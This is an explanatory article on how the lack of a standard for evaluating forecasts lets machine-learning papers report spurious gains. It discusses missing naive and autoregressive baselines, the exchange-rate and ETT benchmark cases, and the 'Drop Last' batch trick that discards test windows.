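# How the lack of a standard way to evaluate forecasts has produced spurious results in machine-learning papers

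## How forecasts are evaluated, and the claim that the lack of a standard does harm

Time-series forecasting means using a quantity's past values to predict its future ones, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or next month's sales. For most of its history, statisticians and econometricians did this work. In recent years, machine-learning researchers have proposed many neural networks for the task, and a typical paper contains a table in which the new network has a lower error than earlier methods.

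Some results tables in forecasting papers are misleading. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) argued in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* that the field has no generally accepted standard for evaluating forecasts, and that weak methods can therefore look strong, which harms newcomers and wastes research funding. Whether they are right depends on how researchers get from a file of measurements to a line in a results table, a process that involves more choices than an outsider might expect.

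### The elements of a forecast

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time. Take an invented household whose electricity use over ten days, in kilowatt-hours, runs as follows:

13, 12, 14, 12, 14, 19, 15, 14, 16, 12

A forecaster at the end of day 7 knows the first seven values and wants the next three. Day 7 is the forecast origin, the last point in time whose data the forecaster may use. Three days is the horizon, the number of steps the forecast reaches ahead. Many models do not read the whole past but only a look-back window, a stretch of recent values, which might here be the last three: 14, 19, 15. A model that returns a single number for each future day makes a point forecast. (A probabilistic forecast would give a distribution for each day. Hewamalage and colleagues deal with point forecasts only.)

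Two very simple methods will do for a comparison. The naive forecast repeats the last observed value, so it predicts 15 for each of the three days. The other method predicts the average of the look-back window, which is 16. The household actually used 14, 16 and 12. If e stands for the error on one day, the actual value minus the forecast, and n for the number of errors, the two most common summaries are the mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean squared error (MSE):

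MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

MSE = (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n

The naive forecast has errors of −1, 1 and −3, which give an MAE of 1.67 and an MSE of 3.67. The average has errors of −2, 0 and −4, which give an MAE of 2 and an MSE of 6.67. The naive forecast is more accurate on both measures. The MSE gives the largest error more weight because it squares the errors.

Moving the origin back by one day changes the winner, even though the series, methods and measure stay the same. Use on day 6 was unusual, at 19, and the naive forecast repeats that figure for days 7 to 9, when the household used 15, 14 and 16. Its MAE is 4. The average of days 4 to 6 is 15, which gives an MAE of 0.67.

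### The steps of an evaluation

An evaluation protocol is the full set of rules for a comparison. It has about seven steps, and the evaluator makes a choice at each.

The evaluator begins by splitting the data, usually into a training part, a validation part for choosing settings and a test part for the final score. A fixed-origin evaluation makes its forecasts from a single origin. A rolling-origin evaluation repeats this from several successive origins, which guards against accidents like day 6. The evaluator must then decide whether the training part grows or slides forward, and whether to refit the model at each origin or only feed it the newer values. *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026) compares a single static split with a rolling origin and monthly refitting, using the same daily records of PM10, a form of particulate air pollution.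 Both protocols test on the last two years of each series. Under the static split, training stops three quarters of the way through the history before the test period, so at the median European station the model's newest training data are about 637 days old when the test begins.

The next choice is the baselines, the methods that the new one has to beat. They may include the naive forecast, the seasonal naive forecast (which repeats the value from one full season earlier, such as the same hour yesterday) and established statistical models, or they may be only other neural networks. Authors are free to leave any of these out.

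Then the evaluator tunes the methods by searching for the settings at which each does best, such as the length of the look-back window. *ReNF* (2025), which proposes a neural forecaster, searches over windows of 336, 512 and 720 steps for every model in its comparison, while other papers fix a single length for all models. In *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026), Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada report that lengthening the window from 96 to 720 steps lowered the MSE of CycleNet-Linear, a small linear model, from 0.486 to 0.406 on a dataset of road traffic. They note that the effect of the window is often larger than the gap between competing models.

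A model can also either predict all future steps at once or predict one step at a time, using each prediction as input for the next. In the second procedure, early errors feed into later ones, so if the models in a comparison use different procedures, differences in their results may reflect the procedure more than the model.

Scoring a forecast requires an error measure. Hewamalage and colleagues list more than forty, and as far as they know, every one of them breaks down on some type of series. Even the two simplest, MSE and MAE, have different optimal forecasts. The mean of the possible outcomes minimises expected squared error, while the median minimises expected absolute error.

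The evaluator then has an error for each series at each origin and each step of the horizon, and has to average them. A few bad series can dominate the arithmetic mean, while the median hides them. The evaluator must also choose the order in which to average. In their preprint, Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a single average over a long horizon mixes different problems, since short-term fluctuations may dominate a 1-step forecast while trend and season dominate a 400-step forecast.

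The last step is a statistical test of whether the difference between two methods is larger than chance would produce. Hewamalage and colleagues mark it as optional in their outline of the process.

Even two options at each of the seven steps would give 128 possible protocols. Most are defensible for some purpose, so an unsuitable one is hard to spot in a finished paper.

### Why the routine of classification does not carry over

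Researchers in other branches of machine learning have less freedom to choose how they evaluate a model. In classification (sorting photographs by what they show, for instance), they commonly use k-fold cross-validation. They shuffle the labelled examples and divide them into k equal parts, often five or ten. They train the model on all parts but one, measure its error on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. They use these errors to choose the model's settings, then run the model on a separate test set and report one of a few familiar measures, such as precision, recall or the area under the curve. Hewamalage and colleagues treat this routine as an example of an established standard.

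The routine assumes that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. In a time series, observations tend to depend on one another, and their distribution tends to change over time.

Forecasting examples are not independent, because neighbouring values resemble each other and because forecasters cut the examples from one continuous record. With a look-back window of 96 steps and a horizon of 96, each example covers 192 consecutive values. The example that starts one step later shares 191 of them, including 95 of the 96 values that the model has to predict. If a researcher split these examples at random into training and test sets, the training set would contain nearly all the values that the model has to predict in the test.

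The unchanging distribution is the property that statisticians call stationarity. In its strong form it requires that the joint distribution F of any stretch of the series stay the same wherever along the series one looks:

F(y_{t+τ}, …, y_{t+n+τ}) = F(y_t, …, y_{t+n}) for every shift τ

A trend, a seasonal cycle, a change in variability or a sudden break, such as the household buying an electric car, violates this condition. Error measures can also become unreliable. A percentage error divides by the actual value, so it becomes enormous when that value is close to zero. A measure that divides by the average of the series loses its meaning if the series has since tripled.

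Hewamalage and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo that shuffled k-fold cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict from a fixed number of past values, provided that the series is stationary and the model's errors show no pattern over time. They recommend it, with those checks, for short series, where a rolling origin would leave too little data to train on. For longer series they usually prefer a rolling origin. They therefore give their advice as flow charts and a checklist for choosing a protocol to suit the data. This complicates the complaint about a missing standard, because if no single protocol suits all series, the gap is partly due to the nature of forecasting, and a standard could at most be a set of rules for choosing a protocol.

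### The long-horizon benchmark

Machine-learning researchers have nonetheless settled on a shared routine for one type of problem, forecasts that reach hundreds of steps ahead. Most of the disputed results come from this routine, which uses a small number of public datasets.

| Dataset | What it records | Variables | Interval | Time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Oil temperature and load of electricity transformers in China, 2016–2018 | 7 | 1 hour | 17,420 |
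| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same transformers at finer resolution | 7 | 15 minutes | 69,680 |
| Electricity | Consumption of 321 customers, 2012–2014 | 321 | 1 hour | 26,304 |
| Traffic | Road occupancy on San Francisco freeways, 2015–2016 | 862 | 1 hour | 17,544 |
| Weather | Meteorological indicators in Germany, 2020 | 21 | 10 minutes | 52,696 |
| Exchange | Daily exchange rates of eight countries, 1990–2016 | 8 | 1 day | 7,588 |
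| Illness | Patients with influenza-like illness in the United States, 2002–2021 | 7 | 1 week | 966 |

The descriptions follow *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022). The sizes come from Ait Yahia and colleagues, who leave out Illness; its figures come from *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Long-term Forecasting* (2024).

Models forecast 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps ahead, but the length of a step varies by dataset. A 720-step forecast covers 30 days of hourly electricity use, five days of weather, and about two years of daily exchange rates. The illness dataset is too short for such horizons, since 720 weeks would take up three quarters of the record. *Interpretability for Time Series Transformers using A Concept Bottleneck Framework* (2024) lists 24 steps for illness and 96 for the other datasets.

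Researchers split the data chronologically. For the ETT datasets, they use 12 months for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing. The other datasets that Ait Yahia and colleagues describe have a 70/10/20 per cent split. Researchers slide the window forward one step at a time, so the test examples overlap heavily. They report MSE and MAE for each horizon, or the average over all four.

These errors are computed on standardised variables, not in original units such as degrees or kilowatt-hours. Before training, the researcher subtracts each variable's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both taken from the training part of the data. This allows errors to be averaged over variables with different units. If the test period resembled the training period, always predicting the training mean would give an MSE of about 1, so an MSE of 0.37 means that the average squared error is about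 37 per cent of the variable's ordinary variance. Whether 0.37 is good depends on how much of the variation a trivial method would have captured.

The routine goes back to *Informer* (2020), which introduced both a neural network and the ETT data. Its version differed from today's, with horizons from 24 to 960 steps and a "Weather" dataset of hourly readings from nearly 1,600 places in the United States, whereas the dataset now called "Weather" is German. The paper on a later network, Autoformer, extended the coverage to weather, health and finance, according to *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters* (2025). According to *It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), earlier deep-learning studies had each picked four to six datasets of their own, and the new collection quickly became the most widely used because it was easy to handle and moderate in size. In *Are We Winning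 the Wrong Game?*, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) call the resulting notion of success "reproducible but narrowly defined".

*Predict Backbone, Graft Dynamics* (2026), a paper from November, still tests on the four ETT datasets, Weather, Electricity and Traffic at the four usual horizons. It leaves out Exchange and Illness. Such omissions are common, so even the list of datasets is a choice. *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022), for example, uses eight datasets and sets Exchange apart, on the grounds that financial series differ from the others in predictability.

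### What makes a result spurious

A result is spurious if a paper reports that a new method forecasts better than existing ones, but the advantage would disappear under a sound comparison. In a sound comparison, every method is competently tuned and uses only what was known at the forecast origin. The comparison also includes the obvious simple methods, and the test is large enough to distinguish a real difference from luck. When a result is spurious, the new method's expected error on fresh data is no lower than that of the best existing method, properly run. "Spurious" describes the claim, and the method may still be useful on other data.

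Hewamalage and colleagues attribute the faults they describe to unfamiliarity with forecasting, which can produce spurious results without any intent to deceive.

A result is irreproducible if others who repeat the procedure get different numbers. This is a separate defect from being spurious, since a spurious result may reproduce perfectly. Two cases from the 2022 paper, both on the Exchange data, show the difference. Autoformer's published MSE at a horizon of 192 days was 0.300, and Hewamalage and colleagues got 0.299 when they ran it again. But the naive forecast, which repeats the last known rate, scored 0.158, so Autoformer's apparent lead over the other networks in its table was of no value on these data. FiLM, another network, had a published MSE of 0.727 at 720 days, better than the naive forecast's 0.817. Five attempts with the published code, each averaging five runs, gave values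 between 1.100 and 1.491, and Hewamalage and colleagues concluded that the reported advantage was most likely due to chance.

There are also real gains too small to matter. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto ask what has truly improved when a model lowers the MSE by 0.003. The reduction may well have no practical use, but it is real if it persists on new data and against proper baselines. Spurious gains and real but trivial ones look alike in a published table, since both appear as a slightly smaller number in bold type.

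### The argument of 2022

The three authors worked across the two fields. When the paper appeared, Hansika Hewamalage was a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales and had done the work as part of a doctorate at Monash University in Australia. Klaus Ackermann was in Monash's department of econometrics and business statistics, and Christoph Bergmeir was in its department of data science and AI. They wrote the paper as a tutorial for machine-learning researchers and criticized published work to show why the tutorial was needed.

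Their explanation of the problem is partly historical. Neural networks came to dominate image recognition and language processing well before they were competitive in forecasting, because forecasting with them required large collections of time series that became available only later. A classical method such as exponential smoothing, which forecasts from a weighted average of past values, can work with very little data. Forecasting therefore stayed with statisticians and econometricians, and so did the knowledge of how to test a forecast. Companies later gave forecasting work to newly hired data scientists, who knew machine learning well but were less aware of decades of forecasting research.

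The argument itself takes up only a few sentences of the paper. Laid out in steps, it has four premises:

1. No generally accepted standard for evaluating forecasts exists.
2. The freedom this leaves allows weak methods to look strong, and many papers contain spurious results.
3. Researchers new to the field cannot tell the methods that work from those that do not.
4. As a consequence, progress slows and resources go to waste.

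The support for these premises is uneven. The paper backs the claim that weak methods can look strong with experiments, including the reruns of Autoformer and FiLM. It says that newcomers are confused but does not test this. It illustrates the claim about waste with Autoformer, which needs either hours on an ordinary processor or a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory to forecast exchange rates, and still does worse than a method requiring essentially no computation. The preprint of March 2022 mentions "slower progress and waste of resources", but the version published in the journal *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* in December mentions only the waste. The journal version is easier to defend, because hours of computing are easier to count than progress that never happened.

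The paper also gives two slightly different accounts of the cause. Its conclusion attributes the problem to a lack of established best practices, while its abstract says that knowledge of forecast evaluation exists but is not common among machine-learning researchers. The omission of the naive forecast on exchange rates fits the abstract's account better, because economists had long regarded the assumption of no change as the benchmark to beat. The choice among forty error measures fits the conclusion's account, because specialists disagree about that too. A good textbook and stricter reviewers would help a great deal if the main problem is ignorance, but a real lack of agreement would call for a common protocol. The paper warns, however, that when an original set-up is flawed, every later paper that copies it for comparison inherits the flaw.

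## Papers that leave out simple baselines

The choice of baselines is the easiest part of an evaluation for an outsider to check. The results table shows which methods are missing, and anyone can run them on the same public data. Several groups have done so and found that decades-old methods match or beat recent neural networks on some of the standard datasets.

### Three simple methods

The naive forecast and the seasonal naive forecast each fit in a one-line formula. Let y_t be the value at the forecast origin t, ŷ_{t+h} the forecast for h steps later, and m the length of the season, which is 24 for hourly data with a daily cycle. The naive forecast is

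ŷ_{t+h} = y_t

and the seasonal naive forecast is

ŷ_{t+h} = y_{t+h−m} for h ≤ m

Beyond one season, the seasonal method repeats the same values again.

These two methods have nothing to estimate. Autoregression does. It predicts the next value as a constant plus a weighted sum of the last L values, which statisticians call lags:

ŷ_{t+1} = α₀ + α₁y_t + α₂y_{t−1} + … + α_L y_{t−L+1}

In their preprint, Hewamalage and colleagues describe how to prepare the data for estimating the weights. The forecaster cuts the training series into overlapping rows of L + 1 consecutive values. The last value in each row is the target, and the others are the inputs. To forecast several steps ahead, the model uses its own predictions as inputs.

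Both naive forecasts are special cases of autoregression. The naive forecast puts a weight of 1 on the latest value, and the seasonal naive forecast puts a weight of 1 on the value one season back. Estimating the weights can therefore improve on both. Suppose a series is stationary, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between values one season apart. The seasonal naive forecast has an expected squared error of 2(1 − ρ), and multiplying last season's value by ρ lowers this to 1 − ρ². The errors are 0.40 and 0.36 if ρ is 0.8, and 1 and 0.75 if ρ is 0.5. In the second case, the seasonal naive forecast is no better than always predicting the mean. A neural network could thus clearly beat the seasonal naive forecast just by learning a sensible weight, which is a reason to include autoregression as a baseline too.

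### Why nothing beats the naive forecast on a random walk

In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus noise:

y_{t+1} = y_t + ε_{t+1}

The noise terms have a mean of zero and a variance of σ², and nothing in the past helps predict them. After h steps, the series equals y_t plus the sum of h noise terms.

Any rival forecast can be written as y_t + d, where d is its departure from the naive forecast. The departure may depend on the past in any way, however elaborate the model, but it cannot depend on future noise. The expected squared error of the rival is

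E[(ε_{t+1} + … + ε_{t+h} − d)²] = hσ² + E[d²]

Expanding the square also produces a term containing the product of d and the future noise, which averages zero because the noise has mean zero whatever happened before. The term hσ² is the same for every method, so any method that departs from the naive forecast has a larger expected squared error, by E[d²].

The result depends on the noise having a mean of zero. If the series drifted upwards by a known amount at each step, the best forecast would add that drift. The variance of the noise may change over time, however. Hewamalage and colleagues note that the volatility of financial prices is predictable, but predicting that prices will move a lot tomorrow does not show which way they will move, so it does not improve a point forecast.

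Hewamalage and colleagues also simulated a random walk and forecast it from a rolling origin. The naive forecast had a root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the MSE) of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for a neural network, 1.00 for a support vector machine and 1.01 for a random forest. They had trained the three models on the changes between successive values, which kept the predictions close to the naive forecast. With gaps this small, one of the models could easily beat the naive forecast by luck in a short test.

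### Why plots deceive

Papers often plot the forecasts against the actual values, and a method with no predictive power can look excellent on such a plot. In the household example, electricity use was 14 on day 5, 19 on day 6 and 15 on day 7. A naive forecast that moves its origin forward each day predicts 14 for day 6 and 19 for day 7, so it misses by 5 and then by 4. On a plot, its curve is the actual series shifted one day to the right, so its peak has exactly the right height but comes a day late.

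When a plot shows several hundred points, a shift of one time step is barely visible. Readers look to the nearest part of the other curve, which lies to the side, so they judge the horizontal distance between the curves. The forecast error is the vertical distance between them on the same date, which can be large where the series is steep, even if the curves nearly touch.

Hewamalage and colleagues illustrate this with a monthly series with a yearly season. The rolling naive forecast appears to follow the series closely and has an RMSE of 31.23. An exponential smoothing model does slightly better, at 29.93.

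A plot can also make a good forecast look bad. The naive forecast from a single origin is a flat line, and a practitioner may take it for a malfunction because no real series looks like that. On a simulated random walk with a horizon of 60 steps, the flat line had the lowest RMSE, at 3.04, compared with 3.18 for the random forest, 6.44 for a standard statistical model (ARIMA), 17.88 for the support vector machine and 35.22 for the neural network. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend using plots mainly to check for gross mistakes.

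### The exchange-rate case

Exchange rates are the best-known example of a series that behaves much like a random walk. Traders act on any public information about a currency's future value, so the current price should already reflect that information, and past prices alone should be of little help in predicting future ones. Hewamalage and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which the economist Barbara Rossi found that the random walk without drift was the hardest benchmark to beat, even for models that use additional economic data.

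The paper that introduced Autoformer compared it on the Exchange data only with other complex models. Hewamalage and colleagues found that the naive forecast's lead at 192 days, described earlier, also holds at the other three horizons, and on the MAE as well as the MSE shown in the table.

| Horizon (days) | Naive forecast | Autoformer, as published | Autoformer, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.078 | 0.197 | 0.149 |
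| 192 | 0.158 | 0.300 | 0.299 |
| 336 | 0.287 | 0.509 | 0.460 |
| 720 | 0.817 | 1.447 | 1.552 |

The naive forecast's errors also show how closely these data resemble a random walk. On a random walk, its squared error averaged over a horizon of H steps is proportional to H + 1. Lengthening the horizon from 96 to 192 days should therefore multiply the error by 1.99, and lengthening it to 336 days should multiply it by 3.47. The actual factors are 2.03 and 3.68. At 720 days the factor should be 7.4 but is 10.5, perhaps because some currencies moved in one direction for long stretches of the test period. The 720-day figure is the least reliable because the test period lasts about 1,500 trading days and fits only two non-overlapping forecasts of that length.

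Autoformer separates a series into a trend and a seasonal part, but the Autoformer paper acknowledges that the exchange rates have no obvious periodicity. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore doubt that this separation could help. They also point out that the dataset leaves out weekends, so the time steps are unevenly spaced and remarks about the length of cycles are probably wrong.

They list eight more papers from 2022 that tested neural networks on the same data without the naive forecast. The claim that neural networks only appeared superior is well supported for exchange rates, because the papers left out a baseline that economists already regarded as the standard, the numbers are public, and the gap is large. This is weak evidence about other datasets, because the naive forecast does poorly on series with a strong daily cycle.

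### The wrong baseline on seasonal data

On seasonal data, a paper can include a classical method and still make the comparison too easy for the new model. The Informer paper, which also introduced the ETT data, won an outstanding paper award in 2021 at AAAI, a leading AI conference. One of its baselines was ARIMA, which predicts a series from its recent values and recent forecast errors. The version it used had no seasonal component, although hourly electricity data have daily, weekly and yearly cycles. Hewamalage and colleagues call this version "a grotesquely misspecified model that would not be used in practice".

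They replaced it with dynamic harmonic regression, a standard method that represents each cycle with sine and cosine waves and models the rest with ARIMA. Each method forecast a single variable. On ETTh1, 720 hours ahead, the better version of Informer had an MSE of 0.257, the original ARIMA 0.659 and the harmonic regression 0.140. On electricity consumption, 960 hours ahead, their MSEs were 0.582, 1.370 and 0.433 respectively. Informer's table did include one method designed for seasonal data, the forecasting tool Prophet, but its MSEs on these two tasks were 2.735 and 6.901, so including a seasonal method does not guarantee a strong baseline.

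In 2022, Ailing Zeng and three co-authors posed a broader challenge in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* Transformers, the type of network behind language models, dominated papers on long-horizon forecasting at the time. Zeng and colleagues compared them with models that have a single linear layer and predict each future value as a weighted sum of the values in the look-back window. Each step of the horizon has its own weights, so the model predicts all steps at once. The linear models beat the leading transformers on all nine standard datasets, often by a wide margin, as Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) recount in *Seeking SOTA*.

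Not every linear variant beat the transformers in every test. DLinear, the best known, had a published MSE of 0.375 on ETTh1 when forecasting 96 steps ahead, compared with 0.449 for Autoformer and 0.395 for FEDformer, both transformers. On ETTh2 at 720 steps, however, DLinear's MSE was 0.605 and FEDformer's was 0.463.

According to Hewamalage and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues attributed most of the transformers' earlier success to the fact that the transformers predicted all steps at once, while the traditional methods they were compared with predicted one step at a time and accumulated errors.

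### Autoregression against recent networks

DLinear has since become a common baseline. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) studies models for genomics, satellite images and time series. It reports that DLinear was the only linear method in the full comparisons for most of the time-series foundation models it examined, which are large models pre-trained on many series. Whether DLinear is a demanding enough test depends on how well older linear methods perform.

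Saqur and colleagues compare autoregression with more than twenty neural models on the four ETT datasets. Bergmeir co-wrote both this paper and the 2022 critique, so the paper continues the same argument and is not an outside check. The table shows some of the paper's MSE figures at a horizon of 96 steps. PatchTST and iTransformer are transformers, TimeMixer and TimeMixer++ combine information at several time scales, and TTM is a small foundation model.

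| Method | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoformer | 0.449 | 0.346 | 0.505 | 0.255 |
| PatchTST | 0.460 | 0.308 | 0.352 | 0.183 |
| iTransformer | 0.386 | 0.297 | 0.334 | 0.180 |
| TimeMixer | 0.375 | 0.289 | 0.320 | 0.175 |
| TimeMixer++ | 0.361 | 0.276 | 0.310 | 0.170 |
| TTM (version A) | 0.363 | 0.262 | 0.283 | 0.158 |
| Autoregression | 0.358 | 0.271 | 0.299 | 0.163 |

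Autoregression beat every network in this selection except TTM. It beat TimeMixer++, the strongest network without pre-training, on 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and horizon. Saqur and colleagues attribute such results to the strong daily cycles in the ETT series, which continue almost unchanged from the training period into the test period. A linear model can reproduce a stable cycle well.

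The comparison has its own weakness, however, because the figures for the networks without pre-training and those for the autoregression rest on different look-back windows. Saqur and colleagues did not run most of the networks. They copied the figures for those without pre-training from *TimeMixer++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), and their autoregression figures are identical to those of Xu and colleagues. *KANMixer* (2025) contains the same numbers for PatchTST and iTransformer on the hourly ETT data and gives their window as 96 steps, the length at which most methods are compared according to *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (Abdelmalak, 2025). On hourly data, 96 steps cover four days, which is too short to contain a weekly cycle. The autoregression used up to 512 steps, or about three weeks.

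*TimeMixer* (2024) reports results both for uniform settings and for settings chosen by a search, and Saqur and colleagues used the uniform ones. *WPMixer* (2024) follows the same two set-ups and includes the window length in its search. With searched settings, TimeMixer's error at 96 steps falls from 0.289 to 0.271 on ETTh2, from 0.320 to 0.291 on ETTm1 and from 0.175 to 0.164 on ETTm2. Autoregression's errors on these datasets are 0.271, 0.299 and 0.163, so it beats TimeMixer with uniform settings but is about level with it when the settings are searched.

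The ETT figures therefore suggest that a well-tuned network forecasts these data little or no better than autoregression, though they do not show that autoregression is better. This still weakens the claims of papers that present a new architecture as an advance.

Xu and colleagues provide a fairer test, because most of the methods in their comparison have a window of 512. They averaged the RMSE over seven datasets (the four ETT sets, Weather, Electricity and Traffic) and four horizons. Their tuned autoregression scored 0.551, DLinear 0.567 and TimesFM, a foundation model that they applied without further training, 0.574. Three foundation models did slightly better than autoregression: MOMENT at 0.550, S²IP-LLM at 0.545 and TTM at 0.538. Xu and colleagues write in their introduction that tuned autoregression "matches or outperforms" every open-source foundation model for time series, which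 slightly overstates these results. TTM's lead over autoregression is only about 2 per cent, but there is no good reason to dismiss it, because TTM also had the best average rank across the 28 tasks.

The same study helps explain why researchers had stopped taking classical methods seriously. Earlier papers had found that Auto-ARIMA, a program that selects the settings of an ARIMA model automatically, did badly. Xu and colleagues give its average RMSE as 0.896. But most versions of the program use only about five lags by default. On hourly data, that covers five hours, so the model can't use the value from the same hour on the previous day. Xu and colleagues allowed up to 512 lags and dropped the error terms from ARIMA, which made the model simpler and much faster to fit. On ETTm1 at 96 steps, the MSE fell from 1.131 to 0.299.

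This also qualifies Zeng and colleagues' explanation that traditional methods did poorly because errors can accumulate when a model predicts one step at a time. The autoregression that Xu and colleagues define predicts this way, yet it does well 720 steps ahead. On these datasets, short windows seem to have hurt the classical baselines more than step-by-step prediction did.

### Where simple methods win and lose

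The results so far come from a few datasets with similar daily cycles. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) built a wider benchmark, *TFB*, with 25 multivariate datasets from ten domains and 8,068 single series. They accuse the field of a "stereotype bias against traditional methods". To illustrate it, they ran two classical methods and four neural models on three datasets. The classical methods are vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from the past values of all the variables, and linear regression on the values in the look-back window. The table shows the forecast errors, with the lowest in each row in bold.

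| Dataset | Vector autoregression | Linear regression | PatchTST | NLinear | FEDformer | Crossformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ (stocks) | **0.462** | 0.616 | 0.567 | 0.522 | 0.547 | 0.745 |
| Wind (energy) | 0.620 | **0.583** | 0.652 | 0.640 | 0.697 | 0.590 |
| Illness | 1.012 | 4.856 | **0.835** | 0.919 | 1.020 | 1.096 |

Vector autoregression won on NASDAQ by a clear margin, and linear regression won narrowly on Wind. On Illness, linear regression's error was almost six times that of PatchTST, possibly because the dataset is small. Its training set has fewer than 700 weeks. Qiu and colleagues tested two window lengths on such data, and the longer, 104 weeks, gives a regression on seven variables 728 inputs. With more coefficients than training examples, a regression can fit the training data perfectly and still forecast very poorly.

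Linear regression was the most accurate of the 21 methods on 929 of the single series, more than any other method. TimesNet, a neural network, came first on 685, but its average was far better because linear regression made enormous errors on some series. Someone who had to pick one method for thousands of series without checking each one would be wise to choose TimesNet.

Qiu and colleagues also found that transformers did better than linear models on datasets with marked seasonality or nonlinear patterns, and that linear models did well on data with trends or sudden shifts. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Saqur and colleagues that simple models suffice for strongly seasonal data. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of linear models, since Qiu and colleagues did not include a long-window autoregression like that of Xu and colleagues.

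Their benchmark also leaves out the naive forecast, which predicts no change. This is a serious omission for stock data, because prices are close to a random walk. Vector autoregression forecast the NASDAQ data better than four neural models did, but the comparison does not show whether any of the five beat the naive forecast.

### Speed and the number of variables

Researchers who omit classical methods can argue that they are too slow or poorly suited to data with many variables. Saqur and colleagues report that a reviewer who recommended accepting their paper raised the point about many variables and added that classical methods are limited when much of the information comes from outside signals.

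The complaint about speed is partly true. Fitting a full ARIMA model with hundreds of lags takes a long time, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that existing programs are generally too slow for it. But a plain autoregression with 512 lags has only 513 parameters, and selecting and fitting it on a graphics processor was more than 30 times faster than the large foundation models and more than three times faster than small ones such as TTM. Naive forecasts need no fitting, and Qiu and colleagues found statistical methods quick enough to refit at every forecast origin, which they considered too time-consuming for neural networks.

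The objection about many variables is valid for vector autoregression. The Traffic dataset has 862 variables, so each equation needs 862 coefficients for every lag. With 15 lags, which cover less than a day, each equation has 12,930 coefficients, more than the roughly 12,300 time steps in the training data. A forecaster would have to restrict the model heavily to use it.

Ordinary autoregression avoids the problem by treating each variable separately. Xu and colleagues estimated one set of weights for all the variables in a dataset, so the model does not grow as variables are added. But it ignores any relationship between variables, such as congestion that spreads from one road to the next. Qiu and colleagues found that methods which use these relationships can be substantially more accurate when the variables are strongly correlated. A network might therefore have a real advantage on such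 data, but demonstrating it requires a baseline that treats the variables separately.

### A fair minimum set of baselines

Saqur and colleagues propose that every paper on a new method include naive forecasts, well-tuned classical models such as ARIMA or exponential smoothing, and simple machine-learning models such as DLinear, with the choice adapted to the data. The proposal is reasonable, but it leaves room for the mistakes that weakened earlier baselines. Informer's table included an ARIMA model, and so did the studies that limited Auto-ARIMA to five lags.

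A stricter minimum would include the naive forecast on every dataset, since it takes almost no effort to compute and reveals cases like the exchange rates. It would also include the seasonal naive forecast wherever a daily, weekly or yearly cycle is plausible. The third baseline would be a linear autoregression whose look-back window is at least as long as the new model's and whose settings are chosen on the validation data. A direct linear model such as DLinear is a useful addition because it shows whether predicting all steps at once makes a difference. The set should also include an established statistical model that can represent the cycles in the data, such as exponential smoothing for one cycle or harmonic regression for several.

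Some datasets need additional baselines. With a handful of related variables, as in the NASDAQ data, vector autoregression takes little compute and may be the strongest competitor. For weather, Saqur and colleagues would add the specialised models that meteorologists use, such as GraphCast, a neural network for global forecasts. GraphCast is neither simple nor classical, but a paper that claims to advance weather forecasting has to beat the methods forecasters already have.

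## Comparisons that treat methods unequally

A paper can include every baseline in this minimum set and still put them at a disadvantage. The new method may have a longer look-back window, more thorough tuning, a different training objective or additional inputs, and may even be tested on different data. Results tables rarely show these differences, and some are visible only in the code.

### Test windows that the code discards

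Neural networks process examples in batches because a graphics processor can handle many at once. If the number of examples is not a multiple of the batch size, the last batch is incomplete, and many programs skip it. Skipping it does little harm during training, because the programs usually shuffle the examples before each pass and skip different ones each time. But test examples stay in chronological order, so the programs always skip the latest ones.

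Qiu and colleagues measured the effect of this "Drop Last" trick on ETTh2. The test period has 2,880 hourly values, so a horizon of 336 hours gives 2,880 − 336 + 1 = 2,545 test windows. With a batch size of 32, the trick discards 17 windows. With a batch size of 512, only four batches are full, so it discards the other 497 windows, almost a fifth of the test. The table shows the errors of three models.

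| Batch size | Windows discarded | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4203 | 0.4874 | 0.4120 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.4138 | 0.4831 | 0.4084 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.3999 | 0.4726 | 0.4022 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.3750 | 0.4539 | 0.3921 |
| 256 | 241 | 0.3561 | 0.4360 | 0.3825 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.3483 | 0.4251 | 0.3736 |

Changing only the batch size reverses the ranking of FEDformer and PatchTST. FEDformer has the lower error on the full test, but PatchTST has the lower error at a batch size of 64, and at 512 its error is 7 per cent lower than FEDformer's.

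The reason is that the last windows were unusually hard, especially for PatchTST. If the batch size affected only which windows counted, PatchTST's average error on the 113 windows discarded at a batch size of 128 was

(2,545 × 0.4203 − 2,432 × 0.3750) / 113 ≈ 1.40

The same calculation gives 0.84 for FEDformer. These 113 windows start within five days of one another, so they are little more than a single forecasting problem. PatchTST gains the most when the program skips them.

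Qiu and colleagues call the trick inappropriate "unless all methods use the same strategy". Their figures support a stricter rule, because the winner changes with the batch size even when all three models share the same one. Unequal batch sizes make the distortion larger. PatchTST at batch size 512 beats FEDformer at 1 by 15 per cent, while FEDformer at 512 beats PatchTST at 1 by 11 per cent. An author who copies a rival method's error score from an older paper may make such a comparison without knowing it.

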